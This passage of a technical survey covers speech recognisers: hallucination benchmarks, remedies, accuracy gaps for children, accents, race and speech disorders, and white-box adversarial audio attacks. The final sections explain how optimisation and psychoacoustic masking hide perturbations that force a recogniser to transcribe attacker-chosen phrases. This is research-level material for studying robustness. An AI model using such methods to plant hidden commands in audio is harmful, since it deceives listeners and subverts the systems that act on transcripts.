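Most users record speech, so tests on real conversations are more relevant than tests on noise such as jackhammers. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on 57,390 segments of company earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries. They chose segments on which the recognisers disagreed most. For each of the 3,611 segments in the final collection, two people marked any text that had no phonetic connection to the audio, and a third settled disagreements.

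| Recogniser | Segments with hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Whisper Large v2 | 43.8% |
| Parakeet (transducer) | 33.7% |
| Canary | 33.6% |
| Canary Flash | 30.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 29.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 23.8% |
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% |

The researchers chose difficult segments, so these rates don't represent everyday use. But they do imply a rough minimum for the whole collection, because even if Whisper Large v3 invented nothing in the other segments, its hallucinations would affect about 1.5% of it. This is close to the figure from Koenecke and colleagues, but the definition here is broader, since a single invented "okay" counts.

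The problem is not specific to OpenAI's models or to attention decoders. Parakeet, a transducer, hallucinated in a third of the segments. Its ten most common phrases made up 83% of its hallucinations, compared with an average of 55% across all seven recognisers. The most frequent phrases across all seven included "you", "okay" and "thank you".

Many of these insertions are harmless, but GPT-4o mini judged that more than a quarter of the hallucinations from every recogniser tested seriously changed the meaning. The share was above 38% for Whisper Large v2 and both Canary models. These shares are less certain because people marked the hallucinations but only a language model rated their severity. WER was again a poor guide, since hallucinations appeared in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen.

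### Short and cut-off speech

The WildASR benchmark includes utterances of fewer than six words and recordings that the researchers cut off mid-sentence or mid-word. Besides WER, Tay and colleagues report a hallucination error rate (HER), the share of transcripts that a language model judges to be hallucinated. The English results were:

| System | Short: WER | Short: HER | Cut off: WER | Cut off: HER |
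|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 | 43.2% | 36.3% | 13.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 35.4% | 15.3% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 27.3% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 38.7% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.7% | 23.3% | 13.0% | 6.1% |
| Scribe V1 | 57.2% | 38.5% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 39.8% | 21.4% | 12.2% | 7.7% |

Short utterances do badly partly because one mishearing can make up the whole transcript. Tay and colleagues also suggest that short utterances give the model little sound to work with, and that developers often remove very short clips from training data. Cut-off speech was easier in English, but its HER was still between 6% and 12%. In Japanese it ranged from 19.5% to 38.5%.

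The two measures often diverge. Gemini 3 Pro had a much higher WER than Nova 2 on short utterances but a lower HER. On short Japanese utterances, Whisper's character error rate was 154.1% and its HER only 9.4%, probably because a few very long outputs accounted for most of the errors. A transcript can also have few wrong words but a serious error, as when "no I can" becomes "no I can't", which reverses the meaning. HER counts such serious distortions as well as pure inventions, so its values are not directly comparable with the 1.4% from the aphasia interviews.

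### What happens inside the model

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, disabled parts of speech recognisers to find where the processing stops reflecting the audio. They used two NVIDIA models, a CTC model whose encoder processes the sound in 18 successive blocks and a transducer whose encoder has 17. They skipped one block at a time by passing its input straight to the next stage.

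Skipping a middle block raised the WER by only 1 to 7 points, but skipping the last block raised it by an average of 101 points in the CTC model and 92 in the transducer. In both models, the last block or two turn a description of the sound into something close to letters, which the decoder needs to produce usable text.

A language model judged 354 outputs from these experiments and found no fluent invented text, though only 120 came from skipping the last block. The others came from skipping a middle block or disrupting the transducer's prediction network. Without its last block, the CTC model mostly produced garbled fragments, and the transducer almost always repeated itself.

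Sayed and colleagues conclude that losing the connection to the audio is necessary for a hallucination but not sufficient. The first half is nearly true by definition, since a hallucination is text that the audio does not support. The experiment does not explain why this loss sometimes leads to a coherent sentence and sometimes to "further further further". The two models may also be poorly suited to studying hallucinations. When they were intact, a simple rule flagged 301 of their transcripts, nearly all because they shared no four-word sequence with the correct text. The judge considered only nine of these fluent inventions. Most of the flagged transcripts contained ordinary errors in short sentences, which is a good reason to distrust "hallucination rates" that rely on such rules alone.

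Aparin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the vectors Whisper's encoder produces, which non-speech clips would get past Whisper's filter. Given one clip that got past and one that did not, the classifier for Large v3 scored the first higher about 77% of the time (chance is 50%), and it did better on later layers. The encoder's vectors therefore contain a warning sign before the decoder writes anything. But Calm-Whisper, a 2025 method, greatly reduced hallucinations by switching off a few of the decoder's self-attention heads, which determine which parts of the text written so far the decoder draws on. Changing either the encoder or the decoder can help, so a remedy that works does not show where the fault began.

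### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to run a separate speech detector first and transcribe only the parts where it finds a voice. A phrase filter searches the finished transcript for phrases the model often invents and removes them, but it may also remove a real "thank you". Fine-tuning trains the model further, for example on noise paired with empty transcripts.

Steering changes the model's internal vectors while it runs. In its basic form, researchers average the vectors for clips that cause hallucinations and for clips that do not, and add a multiple of the difference v to each new vector h:

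h′ = h + α · v

Aparin and colleagues also tried a finer version. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each vector as a long list of features, most of them zero, and the program adjusts only the ten that best predict hallucinations. Projection, the method of Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, removes the part of a vector that points in a direction b associated with hallucinations, where b has length 1:

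h′ = h − α · (h · b) · b

For Large v3, they removed four such directions. Their "gated" version removes them only if Whisper's estimated probability of no speech is at least 5%.

The results for Whisper Large v3 come from two sets of tests. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala averaged their results over three collections of sounds. Aparin and colleagues used city sounds and took the Calm-Whisper results from its developers. The last column gives the WER on clean audiobooks.

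| Remedy | Test sounds | Clips that produce text | WER on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech detector (WhisperX) | three collections | 47.2% → 5.2% | 4.06% → 2.67% |
| Phrase filter | three collections | 47.2% → 44.1% | not reported |
| Gated projection | three collections | 47.2% → 4.1% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
| Projection on every input | three collections | 47.2% → 0.9% | 4.06% → 12.95% |
| Fine-tuning (Calm-Whisper) | city sounds | 96.0% → 15.5% | 2.11% → 2.19% |
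| Decoder heads switched off | city sounds | 96.0% → 24.1% | 2.11% → 3.57% |
| Basic steering | city sounds | 96.0% → 90.2% | 2.11% → 4.11% |
| Feature steering, one layer | city sounds | 96.0% → 30.7% | 2.11% → 2.38% |
| Feature steering, two layers | city sounds | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.11% → 3.70% |

The two sets of tests have different baselines even for the same model on the same audiobooks, so small differences between their results mean little. In the first set, the speech detector looks like the best choice for most uses. Gated projection left slightly fewer hallucinations, but it wrongly discarded 2.86% of the clean audiobook recordings, while the detector discarded none. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest sending doubtful segments to a person instead of deleting them, which would reduce the harm but require someone to listen.

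Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy very little. Feature steering avoids retraining, but it made Chinese recognition much worse. On read sentences, the one-layer version raised the character error rate from 9.3% to 42.9%, and the two-layer version to 59.9%. Aparin and colleagues think the sparse autoencoder was probably never trained on Chinese speech.

All of these tests measure inventions on recordings without speech. A detector that removes silence cannot stop a decoder from completing a cut-off sentence or adding words to a mumbled one. CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper Large v2 fine-tuned to transcribe speech verbatim, offers some evidence on real speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports no harmful hallucinations on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues identified, though ten produced loops. This is a weak test, since Whisper had stopped hallucinating on most of those recordings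 by the end of 2023. The results on earnings calls are more convincing, because CrisperWhisper hallucinated in 21.4% of the segments and the original model in 43.8%.

Another option is to leave the transcript alone and flag suspicious passages for a person to check. Barański and colleagues trained a detector on the internal vectors of Whisper Large v3's decoder. On the earnings calls, the detector caught 58.5% of the transcripts that contained hallucinations, and 46% of its alarms were false. GPT-4o mini, which could compare each transcript with the correct text, caught slightly more, but 70% of its alarms were false.

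## Tests with unusual, processed and synthetic voices

Two people who say "do not delete the file" sound quite different even in a silent room, but a recogniser should write the same five words for both. Testing whether it does is harder than testing the effect of noise, because researchers can add traffic noise to an existing recording but cannot record the same adult at age five. Most tests of altered voices therefore compare different people, who often also say different things.

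### What changes in the sound

When someone says a vowel, the vocal folds in the throat open and close at a regular rate, roughly 100 times a second in many men and 300 times in a young child. This rate determines the pitch. It also produces energy at its multiples, so a 100 Hz voice has energy at 100, 200, 300 Hz and so on. The throat and mouth strengthen some of these frequencies and weaken others. If they formed a plain tube of length L, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips, the strengthened frequencies, or resonances, would be:

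Fₙ = (2n − 1) · c / (4L)

Here c is the speed of sound, about 350 metres a second in warm air. A 17.5 cm tube, about the length of a man's vocal tract, has its first three resonances at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. In a 12 cm tube, which is closer to a young child's vocal tract, they are at about 730, 2,190 and 3,650 Hz.

Speakers form different vowels by moving the tongue and lips, which shifts the resonances of the vocal tract. A child's shorter vocal tract also shifts them, so a recogniser trained mostly on adult speech may mistake a child's vowel for another. High pitch makes this worse, because a 300 Hz voice has energy only at multiples of 300 Hz and may have none near a resonance.

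In a breathy voice, the noise of rushing air replaces part of the regular vibration. In a whisper, the noise replaces all of the vibration, which removes much of the difference between "b" and "p". Tay and colleagues describe older voices as quieter, breathier, hoarser and slower, and children's speech as irregular in rhythm and full of hesitations. A foreign accent mainly changes which sounds people use and which syllables they stress. Dysarthria, a group of disorders that disrupt control of the speech muscles, can change almost every aspect of speech at once. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) lists imprecise consonants, distorted vowels, a nasal sound, unusual rhythm and variable speed.

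### Children, older adults and accents

One part of the WildASR benchmark covers speakers whom standard test collections mostly leave out. The English figures are word error rates and the Chinese ones character error rates:

| System | Children: English | Children: Chinese | Older: English | Older: Chinese | Accents: English | Accents: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 | 27.4% | 54.4% | 2.9% | 51.6% | 6.6% | 59.2% |
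| GPT-4o Transcribe | 29.4% | 39.9% | 1.1% | 36.0% | 2.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.1% | 58.6% | 1.8% | 52.6% | 5.0% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.2% | 55.3% | 0.7% | 41.4% | 3.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.7% | 23.4% | 1.5% | 18.6% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| Scribe V1 | 29.3% | 65.1% | 0.8% | 42.3% | 2.2% | 37.9% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 21.7% | 52.0% | 0.2% | 34.0% | 4.1% | 51.0% |

Even the best of the seven systems got 18.2% of the words wrong in English child speech. The test contains only 300 English clips of children, but every system did badly on them, so the result is probably not due to chance.

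The systems made fewer errors on English recordings of older adults than on ordinary read English, where their error rate averaged 4.1%. This is limited evidence that they handle old voices well, because the group starts at age 50 and many people of 50 sound much like people of 40. The Chinese recordings come from a collection of conversations with very old people, but the clips average only about two seconds, compared with six in English, and short clips cause more errors at any age.

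The Chinese results are far worse overall, but the Chinese and English tests differ in more than language. The Chinese children were three to five years old, and the Chinese "accents" are regional varieties of Mandarin, while the English ones are mostly those of non-native speakers. Qwen2-Audio did much better than the other models in all three Chinese tests, which Tay and colleagues attribute to broader coverage of Chinese in its training data.

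For models that take an instruction, its wording also matters. Tay and colleagues worded the same transcription request to Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten ways. The standard deviation of the error rate across wordings was at most 0.6 points on English but 46.1 points on Chinese child speech, so a single score is a poor measure of how well the model transcribes Chinese-speaking children.

### Why synthetic speech is a poor substitute

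Recordings of children are scarce, but a speech synthesiser can produce thousands of childlike clips with exact transcripts. To find out whether such clips could replace real recordings in tests, Tay and colleagues had a synthesiser read the transcripts of their English recordings of children. Whisper Large v3 got 3.7% of the words wrong on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real speech. A developer who tested only on the synthetic speech would have measured about one-sixth of the real error rate.

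The synthetic clips had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation of real children. Synthesisers learn to read text clearly and fluently, which removes much of what makes young children hard to understand. The comparison covers only one synthesiser and one recogniser, so the size of the gap may differ with others.

In Speech Robust Bench, Whisper large and Parakeet also did better on synthetic accented speech than on real accented recordings. Shah and colleagues generated the synthetic English speech in the voices of speakers with 12 accents. On their scale, where lower is better, Whisper large scored 4.4 on the synthetic speech and 11.2 on the real recordings, and Parakeet scored 3.0 and 11.6. The synthetic and real clips used different sentences, and part of the gap comes from the scoring, which allows for more errors on the synthetic clips because their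 estimated sound quality was lower. Ray and colleagues also used synthetic callers in their simulated customer service calls, so real accents may cause more failures than they measured.

### Pitch, speed and other effects

Software can change a real voice while keeping the words and the speaker the same, which makes for a cleaner experiment. Shah and colleagues separately varied speed and tempo, each from half to double the original, and pitch, by up to an octave in either direction. Playing a recording faster shortens it and raises every frequency. Changing the tempo alters only the length, and a pitch shift leaves the length unchanged. The same category includes stronger bass or treble and musical effects such as chorus and tremolo.

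Canary also performs poorly with these effects in Spanish, especially with changes of pitch and speed. It scored 30.5, while Whisper large scored 9.2.

Shah and colleagues suspect that Whisper's training data included music, film soundtracks and similar material. That can only be part of the explanation, because the small "base" version of Whisper had the same amount of training data but scored 22.5 in English, compared with 2.8 for the large version. A model apparently also needs enough capacity to learn from it.

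A speech recognizer that does well on shifted voices may still do poorly on children's speech. Raising a man's voice by half an octave multiplies all frequencies by 1.41, as if his vocal tract had shrunk from 17.5 cm to 12.4 cm. The resulting resonances are close to a child's, but a child's pitch may be three times as high as the man's original pitch. The shifted recording also keeps the man's steady rhythm and practised consonants.

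### Accent, race and emotion

The best-known evidence on race is now historical. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues found that five commercial recognisers had an average WER of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. A later audit by Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, compared four groups in the Pacific Northwest, including Mexican Americans and members of the Yakama, a Native American people. Although the audit appeared in 2025, it tested the products as they were in 2022:

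| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Mexican American | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The speakers all read the same list of words inside a fixed phrase, "write … today", so differences in grammar or vocabulary cannot explain the gaps. Scott and colleagues connected many errors to particular vowels, such as transcribing "caught" as "cot" or "pen" as "pin". They conclude that pronunciation is a more important source of bias than grammar or vocabulary, but a word list cannot reveal errors caused by grammar, so conversation could produce a different result.

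The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only four speakers, but the differences between products are still striking. Amazon's error rate for its worst group was lower than any other product's rate for its best group. The five-point gap between Black and white speakers is smaller than in 2020, but this is not evidence of progress, because reading single words is a different task.

Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, tested 40 more recent recognisers on private clips from online videos. The ten best overall had error rates of 4.38% to 6.96% on native English, and 6.58% to 12.96% on English from places where it is widely used as a second language, such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines. The gap between native and non-native speakers ranged from 2.15 points for Scribe to 8.04 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. The researchers work for Hume AI, a voice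 technology company. Their accent test has only ten clips for each of 23 accents. They grouped speakers by accent and not by race, so the results cannot show whether the gap for Black Americans has narrowed. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes that gap as a continuing problem.

These error rates are higher than most of WildASR's for accented English. Speech in online videos may be harder to transcribe, or developers may already have tuned their systems to public collections like those WildASR draws on. A model can also handle accents well in one language and fail in another. Canary handled accented English about as well as its competitors, but its error rate was 205 points higher on accented Spanish than on Spanish audiobooks.

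Emotion changes a speaker's voice within minutes. In tests by Ayllon and colleagues, all ten leading systems had error rates 3.25 to 5.14 percentage points higher on excited or laughing speech than on angry or fearful speech. Scribe's rates, for example, were 7.81% and 4.15%. Agitation alone does not explain the difference, since both kinds of speech are agitated. The researchers suggest that laughter and joy distort articulation more and are rarer in training data. Sad, bored or anxious speech was also difficult, with error rates from 7.72% to 11.83%.

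### Men and women

The evidence on gender is mixed. Shah and colleagues measured the gender gap as log₂(WER for women / WER for men), which is 0 if the rates are equal and 1 if the women's rate is twice the men's. On average, the models did worse for women on English and Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men on TED talks, meetings and volunteers' recordings. The gap was largest for Spanish, particularly with Canary.

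Shah and colleagues also write that most models are less robust for women, but their results for individual collections do not support that as a general rule. Some collections are too small to settle the question. The TED test has ten men and six women, so one woman's difficult recording could noticeably change the result.

### Speech disorders

Earlier studies often found error rates above 30% for moderate dysarthria and 60% for severe cases, according to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition*. Until 2023, the largest public English collection of dysarthric speech suitable for repeatable tests had only 16 speakers. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, has since recorded hundreds of people who have Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, or who have had a stroke.

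Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, report a competition in which 22 teams submitted working recognisers. The best had a WER of 8.11% on the final test, compared with 17.82% for unadapted Whisper Large v2 and 22.81% for the newer Whisper Large v3. The improvement is more convincing because neither the speakers nor the sentences in this test appeared in the project's training recordings.

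The scoring was lenient because it capped the error for each recording at 100% and kept the better result from two reference transcripts, one with hesitations and one without. About three quarters of the test speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, and *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that the project's intelligibility ratings are heavily skewed towards minimal impairment. The average error therefore mostly reflects speakers whom listeners can understand fairly well.

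Error rates varied widely between speakers. For those with Parkinson's disease, the winning system averaged 9.61% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so some people must have had far higher rates. Parkinson's disease often makes a voice breathy or even whispered, but Zheng and colleagues broke the results down only by diagnosis, so the effect of whispering is unknown.

Accuracy also depends on what people say. In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025), a Whisper-based recogniser got 7.92% of words wrong when people with severe impairments read commands for a digital assistant, and 30.51% wrong when they spoke freely. A product that understands "turn on the lights" may still fail when the same person dictates a letter.

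### Adapting to a group or a person

The usual remedy is to fine-tune a recogniser on speech from the group it transcribes badly. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) fine-tuned a version of Parakeet on about 950 hours of speech from the Speech Accessibility Project. Their best entry in the project's second challenge had a character error rate of 7.81%, compared with 15.26% for the organisers' baseline. Their versions for live use ran on ordinary processors without a graphics card and were nearly as accurate.

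To see who benefited, they grouped 124 new speakers by how many errors Whisper made on their speech. These are the character error rates of Parakeet on sentences that did not appear in the training data:

| Whisper's error rate | Before fine-tuning | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.38% | 1.91% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 5.57% | 4.04% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 17.00% | 10.89% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 51.88% | 30.62% | 41% |

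Fine-tuning helped most where error rates were highest, but nearly a third of the characters were still wrong for speakers in the last group. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether such transcripts are usable.

They also held back some recordings from 300 training speakers, so that they could compare familiar and unfamiliar voices. Many people in the project read the same prompts, so a new speaker may still say a sentence that the model has heard from others:

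| Speaker | Sentence | Before fine-tuning | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 9.89% | 6.42% | 35% |
| Familiar | New | 9.32% | 5.02% | 46% |
| New | Familiar | 16.18% | 2.58% | 84% |
| Familiar | Familiar | 13.87% | 1.45% | 90% |

For new speakers, fine-tuning looks more than twice as effective when the test repeats prompts from training as when it uses new sentences. The model has partly learned the prompts themselves, which does not help someone who wants to say something else. Familiar prompts are often short commands, which explains some of the difference, but a clear gap remained after the researchers matched prompt lengths.

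On new sentences, fine-tuning removed 46% of the errors for familiar speakers and 35% for new ones, which gives a rough idea of how much it helps to train on a person's own recordings. But the two groups contain different people, and the familiar speakers' training and test recordings came from the same sessions, so a similar room and microphone may account for some of the benefit. Nguyen and colleagues treat personal adaptation as a promising hypothesis and cite earlier work in which personalised models outperformed human listeners on short phrases.

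A separate copy of a large model for every user would take up a lot of storage. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which several teams used in the 2025 challenge to adapt to the whole group, also makes personal versions cheaper. It leaves each large table of learned numbers W unchanged and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + B · A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The correction then takes 16,000 numbers instead of a million. One team combined this method with a vector describing each speaker's voice. The team ranked fourth for preserving meaning but was outside the top five by WER.

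Personal adaptation still requires recordings, which can be exhausting to make for someone with a severe speech disorder. Describing the speaker to the model in words would be easier. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested this by adding clinicians' ratings, such as "breathy voice" or "imprecise consonants", to the instructions of models that accept both sound and text. The descriptions made little or no difference. Even after fine-tuning with such descriptions, Voxtral-Small was equally accurate whether they were correct or incorrect, while Gemma-4-E2B gained slightly from correct ones in two of the conditions.

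## Attacks computed with full access to the recogniser

Anyone can download Whisper or Parakeet, including all the numbers each model learned in training, so both are open to white-box attacks. A program can use these numbers to make thousands of tiny changes to a recording that all push the transcript in the same direction.

### How the search works

Early attacks on existing recordings could spoil a transcript but gave the attacker little control over the wrong words. The best targeted method could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed this limit by treating the attack as a minimisation problem. If x is the recording, f the recogniser and t the text the attacker wants, the task is to find the perturbation δ that minimises

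c · L(f(x + δ), t) + ‖δ‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

The loss L measures how far the recogniser is from writing t. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser, and used the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to t as L. A probability of one in a million gives a loss of 13.8, and a probability of one half gives 0.7. The loss is a better guide for the search than the transcript, which often stays the same while the sound changes. The loss responds to every small change in the sound, so it can show progress before any letter changes.

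The term ‖δ‖² is the energy of the perturbation, which is the sum of the squared changes to all samples. The constant c sets the weight given to a better match relative to this energy. If c is too small, the best solution is to change nothing. The limit ε applies to each sample separately, which prevents short, loud clicks. Carlini and Wagner lowered ε each time the attack succeeded, until they could find no quieter solution.

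For the two-second recording of "do not delete the file", δ is a list of 32,000 numbers, which is far too many to find by trial and error. The program therefore computes a gradient (∇), which contains one slope for each sample and shows how quickly the whole expression would rise if that sample rose slightly. It gets all 32,000 slopes in one pass, by working backwards from the loss through the network and the spectrogram to the audio. Then it moves every sample a short way downhill:

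δ ← δ − η · ∇[c · L(f(x + δ), t) + ‖δ‖²]

Here η is the size of the step. The program cuts off any value beyond ε, computes new slopes and repeats. Developers train recognisers with the same kind of calculation, but they adjust the network instead of the recording. To get these slopes without access to the network's internals, an attacker would have to change one sample at a time and submit about 32,000 recordings for each step.

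Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong phrases for each at random, and made the recogniser output the chosen phrase in all 1,000 cases. On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 dB below the peak of the speech, or 2.8% of its amplitude. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. But the level ranged from −45 to −15 dB in 95% of cases, and a perturbation at −15 dB has 18% of the amplitude of the speech.

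Longer target phrases needed louder perturbations, by about 0.1 dB for each extra character. Making the recogniser transcribe classical music as speech needed a perturbation averaging −20 dB, but a much quieter one, below −45 dB, could make it transcribe speech as nothing. Carlini and Wagner think the ease of erasing speech partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack, since the program can erase the sounds it does not need and keep those that fit the target.

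Adding random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of normal speech made the attack fail. Carlini and Wagner could compute perturbations that withstood such noise, but these were about 10 dB louder. None of their examples worked when played through a loudspeaker, although *Imperio* (2019) later reported targeted attacks that did.

### Why tolerance of noise does not help

A very simple recogniser shows how such small changes can have such large effects. Suppose it decides whether one second of audio contains the word "not" by multiplying each of the 16,000 samples by a weight and adding up the results:

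score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀₀x₁₆₀₀₀

Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights adds 0.001 to a sample if its weight is positive and subtracts 0.001 if it is negative. Every change then raises the score, and the total is

16,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.16

Random noise of the same strength also changes each sample by 0.001, but without regard to the weights, so most of the changes cancel out. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of samples:

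√16,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0013

The computed sound and the noise have the same energy and therefore the same SNR, but the computed sound moves the score about 126 times as far. If a shift of 0.1 is needed to change the decision, the attack succeeds easily, while the noise would have to produce a shift 79 times its typical size. To match the attack's effect, the noise would need 126 times the amplitude, an increase of 42 dB.

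A recogniser that has learned to cope with traffic or café noise may still be easy to attack. Random noise practically never lines up with thousands of weights, so the effects of the noise in the recogniser's training recordings mostly cancelled out.

Real recognisers are not linear, so the linear example explains untargeted attacks better than targeted ones. When Carlini and Wagner moved a recording straight in the direction given by the first set of slopes, the loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off before the transcript matched the target. They attribute this to the calculation of the frequency features and the many steps of DeepSpeech's network, which make the slopes change as the sound changes. Moving in one direction was still enough to cause arbitrary errors.

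### Hiding a perturbation beneath speech

The limit ε comes from research on images, where a tiny change to every pixel is invisible. In audio, a tiny change to every sample can be audible as a faint hiss, especially in the pauses between words. *Disappeared Command* (2022) adds that attacks on speech need much larger changes than attacks on images, so methods borrowed from image research often hide the changes poorly.

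Attackers can hide the added sound better by exploiting the limits of human hearing. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, which is called frequency masking. While a 1,000 Hz tone is playing at 60 dB, a listener will miss a much weaker tone at a slightly higher frequency, even if that tone would be easy to hear alone. A loud sound can also mask quieter ones shortly before or after it, which is called temporal masking. MP3 compression relies on these effects to save space. For each short stretch of sound and each frequency band, the software estimates the level a sound must exceed for people to notice it, called the hearing threshold, and stores less detail below that level.

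An attacker can use the same thresholds to decide where to add sound. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) computed them from the original recording with the psychoacoustic model used for MP3. At each step of the search, their program scaled down the changes at frequencies and moments where they had little room left below the threshold, so most of the perturbation went where the speech would cover it.

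The attacks targeted Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with a separate dictionary and a search through possible word sequences. Kaldi transcribed one altered recording, a newspaper sentence about the cost of a Disney project, as "I am a space invader coming for you". In tests with random pairs of recordings and target phrases, between 91% and 98% of the attacks eventually succeeded. Attacks that stayed close to the hearing thresholds generally took longer.

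Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, added the thresholds to the objective itself:

L(f(x + δ), t) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here p(k) is the strength of the perturbation at frequency k, in decibels, and θ(k) is the threshold. The penalty is zero where the perturbation is below the threshold and grows with every decibel above it. Qin and colleagues started from a small perturbation that already fooled the recogniser, then replaced the limit ε with this penalty. The perturbation could then be fairly strong under a loud vowel but had to be almost silent in a pause.

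They tested the method on Lingvo, an attention recogniser from Google, using 1,000 audiobook clips and a different target sentence of similar length for each. Lingvo transcribed every altered clip as exactly the target sentence, although it had transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without error.

### What listeners noticed

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked each of them one of three questions about 20 examples, to be heard through headphones. They compared their own method with the earlier one by Carlini and Wagner:

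| Answer | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Attack hidden by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It contains background noise" | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Correctly picked the original from a pair | (chance: 50%) | 82% | 66% |
| "It is identical to the original" | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The question about background noise most closely matches the conditions of a real attack, because a victim would hear only the altered recording. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so listeners had little reason to be suspicious. The other answers show that the perturbation was not completely inaudible, because people who could compare the altered recording with the original noticed a difference in a fair number of cases. They improved slightly with practice.

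Masking hid the attack much less well when the attack also had to work despite echo. Qin and colleagues computed a version that worked about half the time in simulated rooms, but listeners heard noise in 83% of these clips, compared with 6% of the clean ones. They heard noise in 100% of the attack clips made without masking.

Schönherr and colleagues tested separately whether people understood the words and how good the recording sounded. In the first test, 22 people listened in a soundproof room and typed what they heard. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones. Nobody understood the hidden sentence or recognised any speech when the researchers played the perturbation by itself. The error rate on the originals was high because the listeners were not native speakers and the newspaper sentences were difficult. Native speakers might have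 noticed more.

In the second test, people rated the quality of altered speech, music and birdsong next to the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the results from 27 listeners, masking clearly improved the ratings, but listeners still usually preferred the original. One recording of birdsong did best, with many ratings above 80 and close to those for the original. Since attackers can often choose the recording, Schönherr and colleagues consider music or birdsong a better cover than speech, where the perturbation must also remove the words already there.

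### What SNR, PESQ and STOI leave out

Most later papers report an SNR instead of a listening test, but SNR does not reflect whether the perturbation lies beneath a vowel or in a silent pause. In the experiments by Schönherr and colleagues, attacks that could exceed the hearing thresholds by up to 20 dB had an average SNR of 21.8 dB, which is cleaner than the 19.4 dB for attacks with no such allowance. But the perturbations in the second group rose less far above the thresholds (3.1 compared with 5.5), and listeners rated that group slightly higher, although the difference in ratings was not significant.

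Papers also define their decibel figures differently. Carlini and Wagner compared the highest peaks of the perturbation and the speech, while an SNR compares their total energy. Speech is well below its peak most of the time, but a perturbation may stay near its peak throughout. A perturbation at −31 dB by their definition can therefore give an SNR well below 31 dB.

PESQ, a measure developed for telephone networks, compares a processed recording with the original and predicts how listeners would rate its quality. Its score can change sharply when a recording is altered in ways that do little harm. In Speech Robust Bench, Shah and colleagues put PESQ's estimates on a scale where higher means worse. Raising the pitch by a quarter of an octave scored 85.7, and adding white noise as strong as the speech scored 86.1. The scores from DNSMOS, which estimates quality with a neural network, were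 much further apart, at 32.2 and 117.3. Because PESQ predicts an overall rating, a recording can score well and still have an audible faint hiss.

STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) predicts how much of a recording people will understand by comparing how the strength of each frequency band changes over time in the clean and processed versions. A perturbation can be audible and still leave every word clear. Listeners in two tests by Schönherr and colleagues understood the altered speech as well as the original but thought it sounded worse. Only a listening test can show whether people would notice an attack, and the result depends on whether they can compare it with the original.

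### The attack on Whisper

DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo all predate Whisper, which was trained on far more varied recordings and copes well with noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether this also protects it from attack. For their untargeted attack, they reversed the search and looked for the perturbation that makes the correct text y as unlikely as possible:

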